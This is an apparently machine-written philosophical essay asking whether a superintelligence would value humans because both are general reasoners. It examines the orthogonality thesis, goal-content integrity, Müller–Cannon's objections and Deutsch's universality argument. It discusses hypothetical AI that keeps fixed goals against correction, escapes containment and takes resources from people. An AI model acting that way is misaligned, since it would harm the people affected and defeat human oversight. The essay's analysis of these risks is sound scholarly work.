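# Would a superintelligence value humans because we too are general reasoners?

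## The question and the argument behind it

According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. How such a mind would treat humans is an open question, but some philosophers and scientists see reason for optimism because it, like humans, could think about anything. On this view, all minds with that ability belong to one class, however much faster or deeper some of them think, and a superintelligence would recognise humans as fellow members and respect them.

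Much work on AI safety assumes that somebody has to give a machine the right goals, and that doing so is hard. If the argument works, nobody has to. A machine built to trade shares or prove theorems would come to respect humans simply by thinking well, and a careless developer would end up with as safe a machine as a careful one. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of research on machine consciousness, includes a hopeful version of this idea, that if rationality and morality go together, as Immanuel Kant held, then more rational machines should be more benevolent. NPR's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) frames the issue as one of persuasion ("Can the weak persuade the strong?") and expresses a tentative hope that beings smarter than humans might also be more reasonable.

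We need to know what "valuing humans" would mean, and which steps lead from general reasoning to good treatment, before we can turn the hope that a superintelligence would value us as fellow general reasoners into an argument.

### Some terms

A general reasoner is a mind that can work on any subject and form new abstract ideas. A child who has never heard of chess or inheritance tax is a general reasoner because she can learn to think about both, while a chess program can only play chess. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom *The Challenge of Value Alignment* also cites, describes the ultimate goal of AI research as a method "applicable across all problem types", so the field is trying to build something like a general reasoner.

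An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which many people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they really want. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

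Not everyone accepts that narrow sense of the word. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses an objection from Müller and Cannon. They argue that a superintelligence by definition outperforms humans in virtually all domains, and that ethics is a domain, so a superintelligence should be better than humans at ethics and should notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. Ethics could be an exception, since the definition covers only "virtually" all domains, but the objection shows why it matters whether someone means skill at reaching goals or reasoning in general.

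The last basic term is moral status, which a being has if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* shows why "for its own sake" matters with an example from Kant, who thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them callous towards other people. That is a reason to treat a dog well, but it doesn't mean that anyone owes the dog good treatment. A superintelligence might likewise have reasons to treat humans well without granting them moral status.

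### Can reasoning change what a mind wants?

The debate goes back to an eighteenth-century disagreement about whether reason alone can move anyone to act. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that it cannot. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debts, but the total matters to him only because he already wants to pay them. For Hume, reasoning can change what we pursue only by correcting a desire that rests on a false belief (the fruit turns out to taste bad) or by showing that the chosen means will fail. He called reason "the slave of the passions" and saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On his view, a superintelligence's powers of reasoning do not settle whether it would value humans or be hostile to them.

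In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant separated ends that depend on somebody's particular desires from ends "assigned by reason alone", which must hold for all rational beings. His candidate for such an end was rational nature itself. He wrote that each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being regards its existence the same way and on the same ground. He did not limit the class to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* explains that Hume based morality on human nature, mainly on people's emotional responses to one another, whereas Kant based it on a rational nature that humans share with all possible finite rational beings. A machine may well lack human emotions. On Hume's view it would then lack what makes morality matter to people, but on Kant's view it could do without them,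 because pure reason can move the will.

### Four things "valuing humans" can mean

Suppose a superintelligence plans to cool its computers by flooding a river valley where four thousand people live. Someone assures the residents that the machine values humans. What have they learned?

The argument may show only that a superintelligence would know that humans matter. It could explain faultlessly why flooding a valley would wrong the people whose homes are there, and still close the dam. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this gap between knowing and caring with evolution. People who study evolutionary biology learn what the process that made them favours, but this doesn't move them to devote their lives to donating to sperm and egg banks.

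The assurance might instead mean that the machine cares about the residents for their own sake, so their well-being is one of its final goals. If a second valley were empty and just as suitable, the machine would take that one, even though the residents can do nothing for it in return.

Or the machine might spare the residents because they are useful. Perhaps they service its turbines and it has no better mechanics. Keeping them alive is then an instrumental goal, which lasts only until the machine has better mechanics. Being useful also doesn't guarantee them a good life in the meantime. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares their situation to that of laying hens. People keep hens, often in terrible conditions, because they have no more efficient way to get eggs, and the pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens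 as well as eggs.

The residents would most like to know that the machine gives them enough weight to protect their interests when those conflict with its own. Suppose using the empty valley would reduce the machine's computing power by a tenth for a century. A machine that gives the residents enough weight would use the empty valley anyway, whereas one that cares about them only slightly might look for an alternative that sacrifices less, fail to find one, and flood them out with regret.

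The argument from general reasoning tries to show that a superintelligence would care about humans enough to protect them. Knowledge is a step toward that care. Sparing people because they are useful is a separate kind of protection, which would work just as well or as badly if humans were not general reasoners.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Threshold: there is one decisive threshold of general reasoning, and humans and a superintelligence are both above it.
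2. Worth: any being above that threshold has moral status.
3. Recognition: a superintelligence would come to know that humans have moral status.
4. Motivation: knowing this would make it care about humans for their own sake.
5. Weight: that care would be strong enough to prevail when it conflicts with the superintelligence's other goals.

It follows that the people in the valley keep their homes, even if that leaves the machine somewhat worse off, and that nobody had to program the machine to leave them alone. This conclusion depends on every premise being true.

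The threshold premise could be false, because there might be a further threshold above the human one, so that a superintelligence differs from humans in kind, much as humans differ from hens. If moral status begins at the higher threshold, humans do not have it, and a perfectly moral machine could flood the valley without wronging them. The worth premise can fail even if the threshold is exactly where the argument puts it. Humans and the machine would then belong to one class, but this would matter no more morally than sharing a blood group. Either failure would also be a problem for recognition, since a superintelligence cannot come to know something false.

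Many philosophers think that beings have moral status because they are sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad to them. Someone who holds this view can establish humans' moral status without the first two premises and keep the other three. But the resulting argument does not depend on general reasoning, and it gives other sentient animals, such as pigs, a claim on the machine too.

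Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend a view much closer to the worth premise. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine without feelings could in principle be a person with the same moral status as a human. In their view, human dignity rests on higher cognitive faculties, not on "the qualities we share with shrimp".

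This helps the argument less than it seems to, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not expect the two powers to emerge spontaneously in future AI systems. Developers would most likely have to design for them. A machine might therefore outreason humans on every subject and still have no sense of justice. General reasoning would then differ from the capacities that give a being its worth, and a defender of the argument would have to say which of the two the threshold is for.

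Even if humans have moral status, a superintelligence might not recognize it. Bostrom describes how an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral facts. Müller and Cannon's point about domains is a reason to doubt that a true superintelligence would lack this faculty, but it does not rule that out.

Even if the machine does find out, it may still not care, and humans are an awkward precedent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that nobody really disputes that pigs are sentient, but "it doesn't do them much good". Some people who eat pork have never thought about the matter. Others have thought about it, agree that pigs matter, and eat pork anyway. This second group shows a failure of motivation if they don't care about pigs at all, and a failure of weight if they care, but too little to stop eating them.

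The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "full moral status" for the strongest protection philosophers usually have in mind. It forbids killing one such being to save several others. It also excludes some considerations entirely, so the pleasure someone would get from a killing does not count in its favour at all. The protection may give way when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there is reason for strong regret. If a superintelligence respected humans to this degree, the need to cool its computers would not come close to justifying the flood.

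Sincere care can fall short of this standard. Bostrom notes that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. The idea of fellowship itself raises a less obvious difficulty. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) considers machines with a moral standing similar to a human's. He argues that persons with appropriate self-respect will sometimes harm others when their own interests warrant it, and that nobody can rely on them never to do so. If the first two premises are true, a superintelligence also has moral status, and its interests count alongside those of the people in the valley. It could respect those people as equals and still put itself first in a hard enough case.

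### How the main versions differ

Few defenders of the argument would want to prove five separate premises. The main versions differ in which ones they strengthen, merge or replace.

Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth try to use a single argument to establish that humans have worth, that the machine would recognize it, and that it would be motivated to act accordingly. The argument starts with the machine pursuing goals and treating them as worth pursuing. If this commits it to valuing its own rational agency, and consistency commits it to valuing the same agency in others, then its own reasoning already commits it to caring about humans, even if it has no prior sympathy for them.

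It is harder to show this way that a superintelligence would give humans much weight. Kant held that the moral law has authority over every personal preference and so ought to prevail when the two conflict, but the argument depends on predicting which would prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant himself doubted that any human being had ever acted from duty alone.

The physicist David Deutsch bases his argument on the correction of errors rather than on the nature of agency. He starts from a strong threshold premise, which is that humans are already universal explainers, minds that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and likens it to science, where people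 guess at explanations and then criticise and test them. If so, a mind can discover that a goal is mistaken much as it discovers that a theory is, and recognition and motivation are the expected results of a long process. Deutsch's conclusion is also more modest than that of the five-premise argument. He believes that artificial general intelligences, machines able to think about as wide a range of things as people can, will pose no greater risk than humans do, according to the description of the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. That is weaker than the weight premise, because humans have flooded valleys where other humans lived.

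A third approach appeals to moral truth, holding that better reasoners discover more truths, including moral ones. This supports recognition and, with a further claim about how moral judgments motivate people, supports motivation as well. But it does not guarantee that the moral truth favours humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists three premises required for the belief that highly intelligent agents would be moral. One is that the true moral claims must be good for humans if AIs apply them. In the five-premise argument, threshold and worth supply this premise.

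A superintelligence's search for moral truth could go badly for humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) describes a scenario in which superintelligences come to understand the universe far better than humans do and find in it some purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Even a machine carefully designed to be friendly might then conclude that humans do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside. The essay also raises the worry that trying to build a friendly machine could leave humans worse off than not trying. To be reliably friendly, a machine would have to be a rational agent that understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and see them thwarted, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge.

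## The orthogonality thesis: can any intelligence have any goal?

According to the argument from general reasoning, a machine able to think about anything would end up caring about people. The orthogonality thesis is the standard reason for doubting this. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that nearly any level of intelligence could logically be combined with nearly any final goal. He imagines one superintelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and another that calculates digits of pi forever. His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

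Bostrom says "more or less any" goal because there are exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The researcher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence* and says the literal thesis is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need years to check what it wants. None of these exceptions concerns morality. Cooling computers by flooding an inhabited valley is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the machine's intelligence, so the thesis covers it.

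Bostrom also chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality". The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Someone who thinks indifference to humans is irrational can therefore accept the thesis too, but a machine's irrationality would not make it any less dangerous to humans.

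### Reasons to think such minds are possible

The orthogonality thesis is easy to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, since a machine could then learn everything about morality and want nothing new. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as at least one of several other things is possible. If moral internalism is true, sincerely judging an act to be wrong necessarily brings some motive against it, but a stronger desire could still outweigh that motive, or a superb planner might never make the judgment. Bostrom adds that a machine might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, in which case no rule about how beliefs motivate would apply to it.

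That answers an objection, but it gives no positive reason to think a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, offers one. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. They would estimate how many a given plan would produce, then search for a plan that produced more. They would still remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. The money would motivate this reasoning but wouldn't help them do it, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

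The argument doesn't extend to impossible goals. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much the aliens paid. A more serious worry is that the paid workers don't need to find paperclips worthwhile, but the unpaid machine might one day consider whether they are. The Arbital entry acknowledges that the strong form of the thesis would be wrong if the machine could stay devoted to paperclips only by having a blind spot that made it less intelligent.

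Armstrong defends the thesis in three steps, beginning with ideal agents and ending with machines that people might build. The ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that pursues, about as well as any agent could, whatever goal its designer gives it. No computer can run AIXI, but suppose an agent with that kind of power wanted paperclips and tried to design a smaller paperclip maker that could exist in our world. Anyone who thinks that no efficient paperclip maker can exist has to say that this designer would fail, and that a determined human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too.

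Armstrong then argues that a machine of roughly human ability could presumably have any goal a human can have, and humans include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. To extend the range further, he imagines a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard and cleverly at almost anything the gunman wants without becoming any less intelligent. A programmer could combine the gunman and the victim in one system, with one part checking the other's progress towards the goal and punishing it for falling short. The whole system would then pursue the gunman's goal with the victim's intelligence.

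Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman machines. There might be some goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have, or all such superintelligences might converge on a small set of goals. He finds convergence very hard to believe, and quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. If convergence were true, even a designer who knew about it and tried everything to build a paperclip maker instead would have to fail.

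He admits that his argument is weaker against the possibility that a few goals are out of reach. But this would help the people in the valley only if those goals included every goal a machine might pursue at their expense, and it is hard to see why they would.

### Possible, easy or likely

These arguments are meant to show that a superintelligence indifferent to humans is possible. People often confuse this with the claims that such a machine would be as easy to build as any other superintelligence and that developers will probably end up building one.

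The possibility claim is enough to refute the view that a superintelligence would necessarily value humans, because if an indifferent superintelligence is possible, reasoning ability alone doesn't guarantee that it would value us. It also undermines the idea that a careless developer would get as safe a machine as a careful one.

The orthogonality thesis does not refute the view that a superintelligence would probably value humans. The thesis is about which goals are possible, and a possible goal can still be very unlikely. An argument on Arbital could lead readers to confuse possibility with likelihood. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so a vast number of chances for at least one of them to have any given property. That is a decent reason to expect that some possible mind wants only paperclips. But developers do not pick minds at random,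 so it is almost no evidence about which ones they will build.

In its strong form, Arbital's thesis is that an agent with a strange goal needs no extra complication or mental defect beyond whatever makes the goal itself hard to achieve. This is a claim about how the finished agent thinks, not about whether human developers could build it as easily as any other agent. Bostrom says explicitly that his own thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including respect for humans. He thought in 2012 that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the thesis obviously true in principle and obviously false in practice, since humans will find some combinations of intelligence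 and goal much easier to build than others.

Even if every goal were equally easy to build in, it would not follow that indifference is likely, because developers who wanted a kind machine could make one. Refuting the claim that a superintelligence would probably value humans requires evidence that Armstrong's ideal agents don't provide, about what developers are aiming for, how well their methods work, and what happens to a machine's goals as it becomes more capable.

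### Why an agent would keep its goal

However, there is a general argument that a machine would keep its goal even after considering whether to change it. Häggström, a mathematician, asks us to imagine a superintelligence that wants to maximise paperclips and begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. If it switched, its future self would work on preserving ecosystems and make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

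Arbital makes the same point with the example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. If he were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he can foresee the murders and judges them by the values he has now. Understanding the pill's effect better would only make him refuse more firmly.

Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and he limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent routinely changes its instrumental goals as it learns more. He also lists exceptions, most of them cases in which changing a final goal would serve the agent's existing goals. In one that is closer to what an optimist would want, an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. It would then welcome the change, but only because it already wanted to be compassionate.

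The argument also implies that a superintelligence that cared about people would refuse any change that would make it stop caring, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. But it undermines the hope that a machine that starts out indifferent would reason its way to caring.

The argument that a superintelligence would resist changes to its goals assumes that it has a definite final goal and knows what that goal is. Humans are not much like this. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. A superintelligence equally unsure of its goals would have a much less definite standard for rejecting changes to them.

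### Could a general reasoner question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they say that any intelligence can have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a goal but never examines the goal. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two can't be combined to show that superintelligence threatens humanity. Their objection matters here because the argument from general reasoning is about general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could stop and ask whether it was worth doing, and a superintelligence with general intelligence might be able to do the same.

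They see four possible answers and reject each, arguing that humans do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström addresses each answer in turn.

Häggström argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do what humans can do. He also rejects the idea that intelligent agents might revise their goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve.

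It is more plausible that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but wouldn't. Häggström is sure it would think hard about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He expects it to examine its final goal sometimes, but says nobody knows how often, and that this may depend on how developers design it.

The remaining answer is that a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal but never revise it. Häggström defends a slightly weaker version, in which it could change the goal but would rarely or never do so outside special bargaining situations, because it would judge every proposed change by the goal it already had.

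The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine which came to see this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This sounds like a trick of definition, and Häggström later concedes that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

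Müller and Cannon also complain that their opponents are arbitrary about which thoughts a machine can have. In their example, a machine built to win at Go is supposed to be clever enough to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and to see that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why it would never notice that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it could consider the idea. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine would correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad. If "bad" means something independent of its goal, such as causing suffering, the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway. He allows that objective moral truths might change this if they existed and could motivate anyone who knew them, though he is sceptical that they do.

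Häggström's argument seems stronger, at least for a machine with a single clear goal. Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise their goals, but by their own account people often do so when one goal conflicts with another. A man who gives up a career to look after his children is judging his ambition by something else he cares about. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no other goal to judge it by. But a superintelligence might have many half-formed goals, as people do, and reflection could then change it a great deal. Whether the change would benefit humans would depend on which goals it started with.

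### Would some goals win out?

The newest criticisms of the thesis concern which goals real machines would have. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, grants that a brilliant machine whose goal is to make paperclips could exist and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it argues that we shouldn't expect a machine that keeps improving itself to keep a trivial goal left over from its training.

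The reason is competition. As a paperclip maker's understanding of physics deepened, it would have to keep translating "paperclip", a human idea about bent wire, into its new picture of the world. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that wanted intelligence and a wide range of options for their own sake would have neither burden, so over time such rivals should win. On this view, selection turns useful means into ends, and intelligence is the most useful means. The essay's example is human curiosity, which presumably began as an urge to explore the next valley and now leads people to map the cosmic microwave background.

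If this is right, a machine that makes endless paperclips is less likely, but humans are no safer, as noted in the essay. A machine that valued intelligence above all else would want more computing power, so it would have a strong reason to take land and resources that humans need.

Critics replied that nobody had claimed competition favours every goal equally. The thesis is about which agents could exist, so facts about which ones would win a contest do not contradict it. One commenter also doubted the claim about which agents would win, pointing out that ants are enormously successful without being very clever, and that many simple programs copying themselves with almost no resources might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing to run the world and would lose if they tried.

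The harder objection is that a machine with a trivial goal might end competition permanently by gaining control of everything before better-adapted rivals appeared. The essay treats this as the central point of disagreement, and replies that permanent control would be very demanding, since the machine would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. That is surely true, but a machine could do all of it to make paperclips, just as the paid paperclip makers would do science for money. The difficulty of staying in control therefore does not show that the machine's goal would have to change. Lumpenspace would count it as evidence against the theory if increasingly capable models kept their exact training targets as their understanding of the world changed.

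Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and questions whether intelligence and values can be separated at all in a mind that has to cope with the real world. In animals, values direct attention to what matters. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, so the animal doesn't have to work out the consequences of eating it. Without such shortcuts, a mind would have too many possibilities to consider. Heylighen estimates that a game of chess with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all, and real life is far more complicated than chess.

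He argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn which continuations are plausible from human writing, and absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

Heylighen gives a good reason to think that any capable mind needs a way to pick out what is relevant, but not that it needs moral values to do so. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10^88 sequences, and they choose which moves to consider without any ethics. His point about human writing is more promising because it concerns how developers actually make these systems. It would support "probably values humans", but for a different reason from the argument from general reasoning. The model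 would treat people well because it had learned from them, not because it had recognised them as fellow reasoners, and a superintelligence made in some other way might not have learned to treat people well.

### Scott Aaronson's doubts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the thesis in principle but doubts that it holds in practice. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he wrote that he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If intelligence and goodness were orthogonal, or at right angles, you could learn nothing about how good a mind was from how intelligent it was. Aaronson thinks the angle is large but less than a right angle. He agrees that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, much as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from goodness.

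His main evidence is education, which he believes has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening human sympathy and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He argues that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis cannot see knowledge as a way to improve people morally. He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best minds.

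The argument from education is weaker than it looks, because knowledge could improve people who already have some sympathy for others, by showing them who is suffering and why, yet do nothing for a mind that has none. Relatedly, Bostrom describes human minds as a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so even very different people are similar by comparison. The Second World War is also a single case, and many of the scientists Aaronson lists were Jews, who had an obvious reason to oppose the Nazis however intelligent they were. The loss of talent from a regime that persecutes people shows that cruelty can weaken the regime, but it does not show that intelligence makes people kind.

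Aaronson anticipates the objection that he relies on human examples, and replies by asking what ChatGPT's goal is. One could say it is to be helpful, to predict the next word, both, or neither. If powerful machines turn out to have several goals, or goals that can change, the paperclip maker is a poor model of them. This seems to be his best point, because the argument for goal preservation applies most clearly to an agent with one fixed goal.

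In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Aaronson was still unsure whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice", but he urged governments to be more cautious. By September 2026 he was far more alarmed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that old predictions about AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites have come true, and that Yudkowsky was right about what would be the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

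## Is there a threshold of general reasoning that humans have passed?

If intelligence alone doesn't determine a superintelligence's goals, the argument from general reasoning needs some other connection between the superintelligence and us. The threshold premise is meant to provide one by putting both in the same class. Many people picture intelligence as a scale, with ants near the bottom, humans some way up and a superintelligence far above. On that view, we no more belong in a superintelligence's class than ants belong in ours. Deutsch argues that the scale has a highest level and that humans have already reached it.

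### One machine for every program

The argument starts with computational universality. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine is universal, meaning it can imitate any other if the other's rules are written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal too, except that their memory is finite and they eventually break down. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch points out that even the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, which runs a washing machine only because somebody gave it that program.

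Deutsch also proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any other quantum computer can. An ordinary universal machine can compute the same functions, though it may take far longer. He concludes that no brain, alien or superintelligence could compute anything that a universal machine with enough memory and time couldn't.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why this would make artificial minds no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that our brains are universal too. Our hardware limits us only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with whatever technology the other mind uses. Our software might still leave us unable to understand some concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that it does, much as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch thinks we can understand any concept, because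 humans are universal explainers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted by a reader in the comments on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), he concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind", only the existing kind of thinking done faster and with more working memory.

### Aliens who say they cannot explain

Suppose aliens show us a device and tell us that we could never understand how it works. Deutsch would ask why not. If the theory is very long, or the calculations are too much for a brain, we can use computers, as people have used pencil and paper for centuries. If the aliens have a special organ for this kind of thought, we could attach an artificial device to ourselves to do the same job, because a part of a brain takes in signals and sends out others, and a device could compute the same signals.

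The aliens might reply that human minds can't hold the idea. Deutsch considers this a bad explanation because people could say it about anything. He compares it to the suggestion that a robot reciting a script replaced Patel a minute ago, which is hard to disprove on the spot but which nobody has a reason to believe. When a limit is real, he says, we can explain it. For example, mathematicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, and they can still reason about a function whose values they can't work out. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, goes further in Naval's *It's Mind Blowing That Our Minds Can't Be Blown* (2021) and calls the idea of incomprehensible aliens an appeal to the supernatural.

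This is a good reason not to give up on a hard problem, but a weaker reason to think that no limit exists. If nobody has explained such a limit, that shows only that we lack a good theory of it. The full explanation might be one of the things we couldn't understand. Deutsch says his belief that all interesting problems can be solved is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute.

### Running a program is not understanding it

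Computational universality implies that if the aliens' thinking is a physical process, some program could reproduce it, and a person with enough paper and time could carry out that program by hand. But the person might not understand what the aliens understand. Someone with a printout of a strong chess program and a long enough life could work out every move in pencil and beat the world champion without learning why any of the moves was good.

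In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Deutsch says that explanatory universality rests on Turing universality. He argues that one could translate any supposed superintelligence down to the level of a Turing machine and "then back up to the explanatory level". The first step is fairly uncontroversial if minds are physical. The second requires turning a program that someone can run into an idea that someone understands, and the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that this will happen.

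Deutsch relies on the same distinction when he talks about chatbots. He says ChatGPT does arithmetic like a student who has practised for the test without getting the point, and that it never knows what multiplication is. If a chatbot can give right answers without understanding, so can a person executing an alien's program.

Computational universality is also too common to be the threshold. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram argues that the computations behind some swirling patterns in nature are ultimately as sophisticated as those in our brains. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind, if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If he's right, the difference between people and apes must be in the software. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to write that program, so his claim that it has no limits is a conjecture. It has some support,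 since people worked out quantum mechanics with much the same brains as their ancestors who told stories around campfires.

### Differences between people

Patel objected that humans themselves don't look universal. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing.

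Deutsch replied that brain damage can limit what a person can learn, but it can't explain the difficulties of a quarter of the population. He thinks the rest is software, meaning what people have learned and what they want. Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work, whereas Deutsch's relatives, who were forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. He thinks someone from a very different culture could understand quantum computing, though they might have to learn a whole new way of thinking first.

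Patel then brought up identical twins adopted by different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, he said, which is hard to explain if the scores reflect culture and choice. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. Patel replied that researchers have never found this trait, yet parents would have to be responding to it reliably. Patel's argument is stronger. Deutsch's hidden trait is possible, but one could propose something like it to explain almost any result, which is Deutsch's own complaint about the aliens.

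Inherited differences in IQ wouldn't refute Deutsch's main claim. People might differ in how quickly they learn but not in what they could ever learn, just as a slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one. But what they could ever learn would then include things that take several lifetimes, and a superintelligence would be dealing with people who have only one.

### When speed and memory are enough

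Häggström dismisses the universality argument. He says that if being a universal explainer protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. A reader objected that Deutsch had never claimed it gave such protection, which seems fair, since Deutsch's point is about what minds can comprehend. But Deutsch did write that humans and AIs would always be equal "in every important sense". In his book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström replies that military power is important too, and that nothing in Deutsch's theory prevents machines from having more of it.

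Deutsch answers that people can add the same hardware to their own brains. Patel doubts that this would be easy, and the machine would have the hardware first anyway. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as the people in the valley it wants to flood, it does the equivalent of 83 years of thinking in the month they spend preparing their objections. They might be able to follow every argument it made, but the dam would close long before they finished.

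This doesn't refute the threshold premise, because the machine and the residents could belong to the same class of minds and still have hopelessly unequal chances in a dispute.

### What an ant could not ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer suspects that a superintelligence would have options that human concepts hardly fit. No human can give an example of something no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside ant colonies and spear them. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans around, but they can't form the idea of an anteater farm. In another story, a fungus is killing the colonies, and the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They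 lead infected ants away but cannot develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

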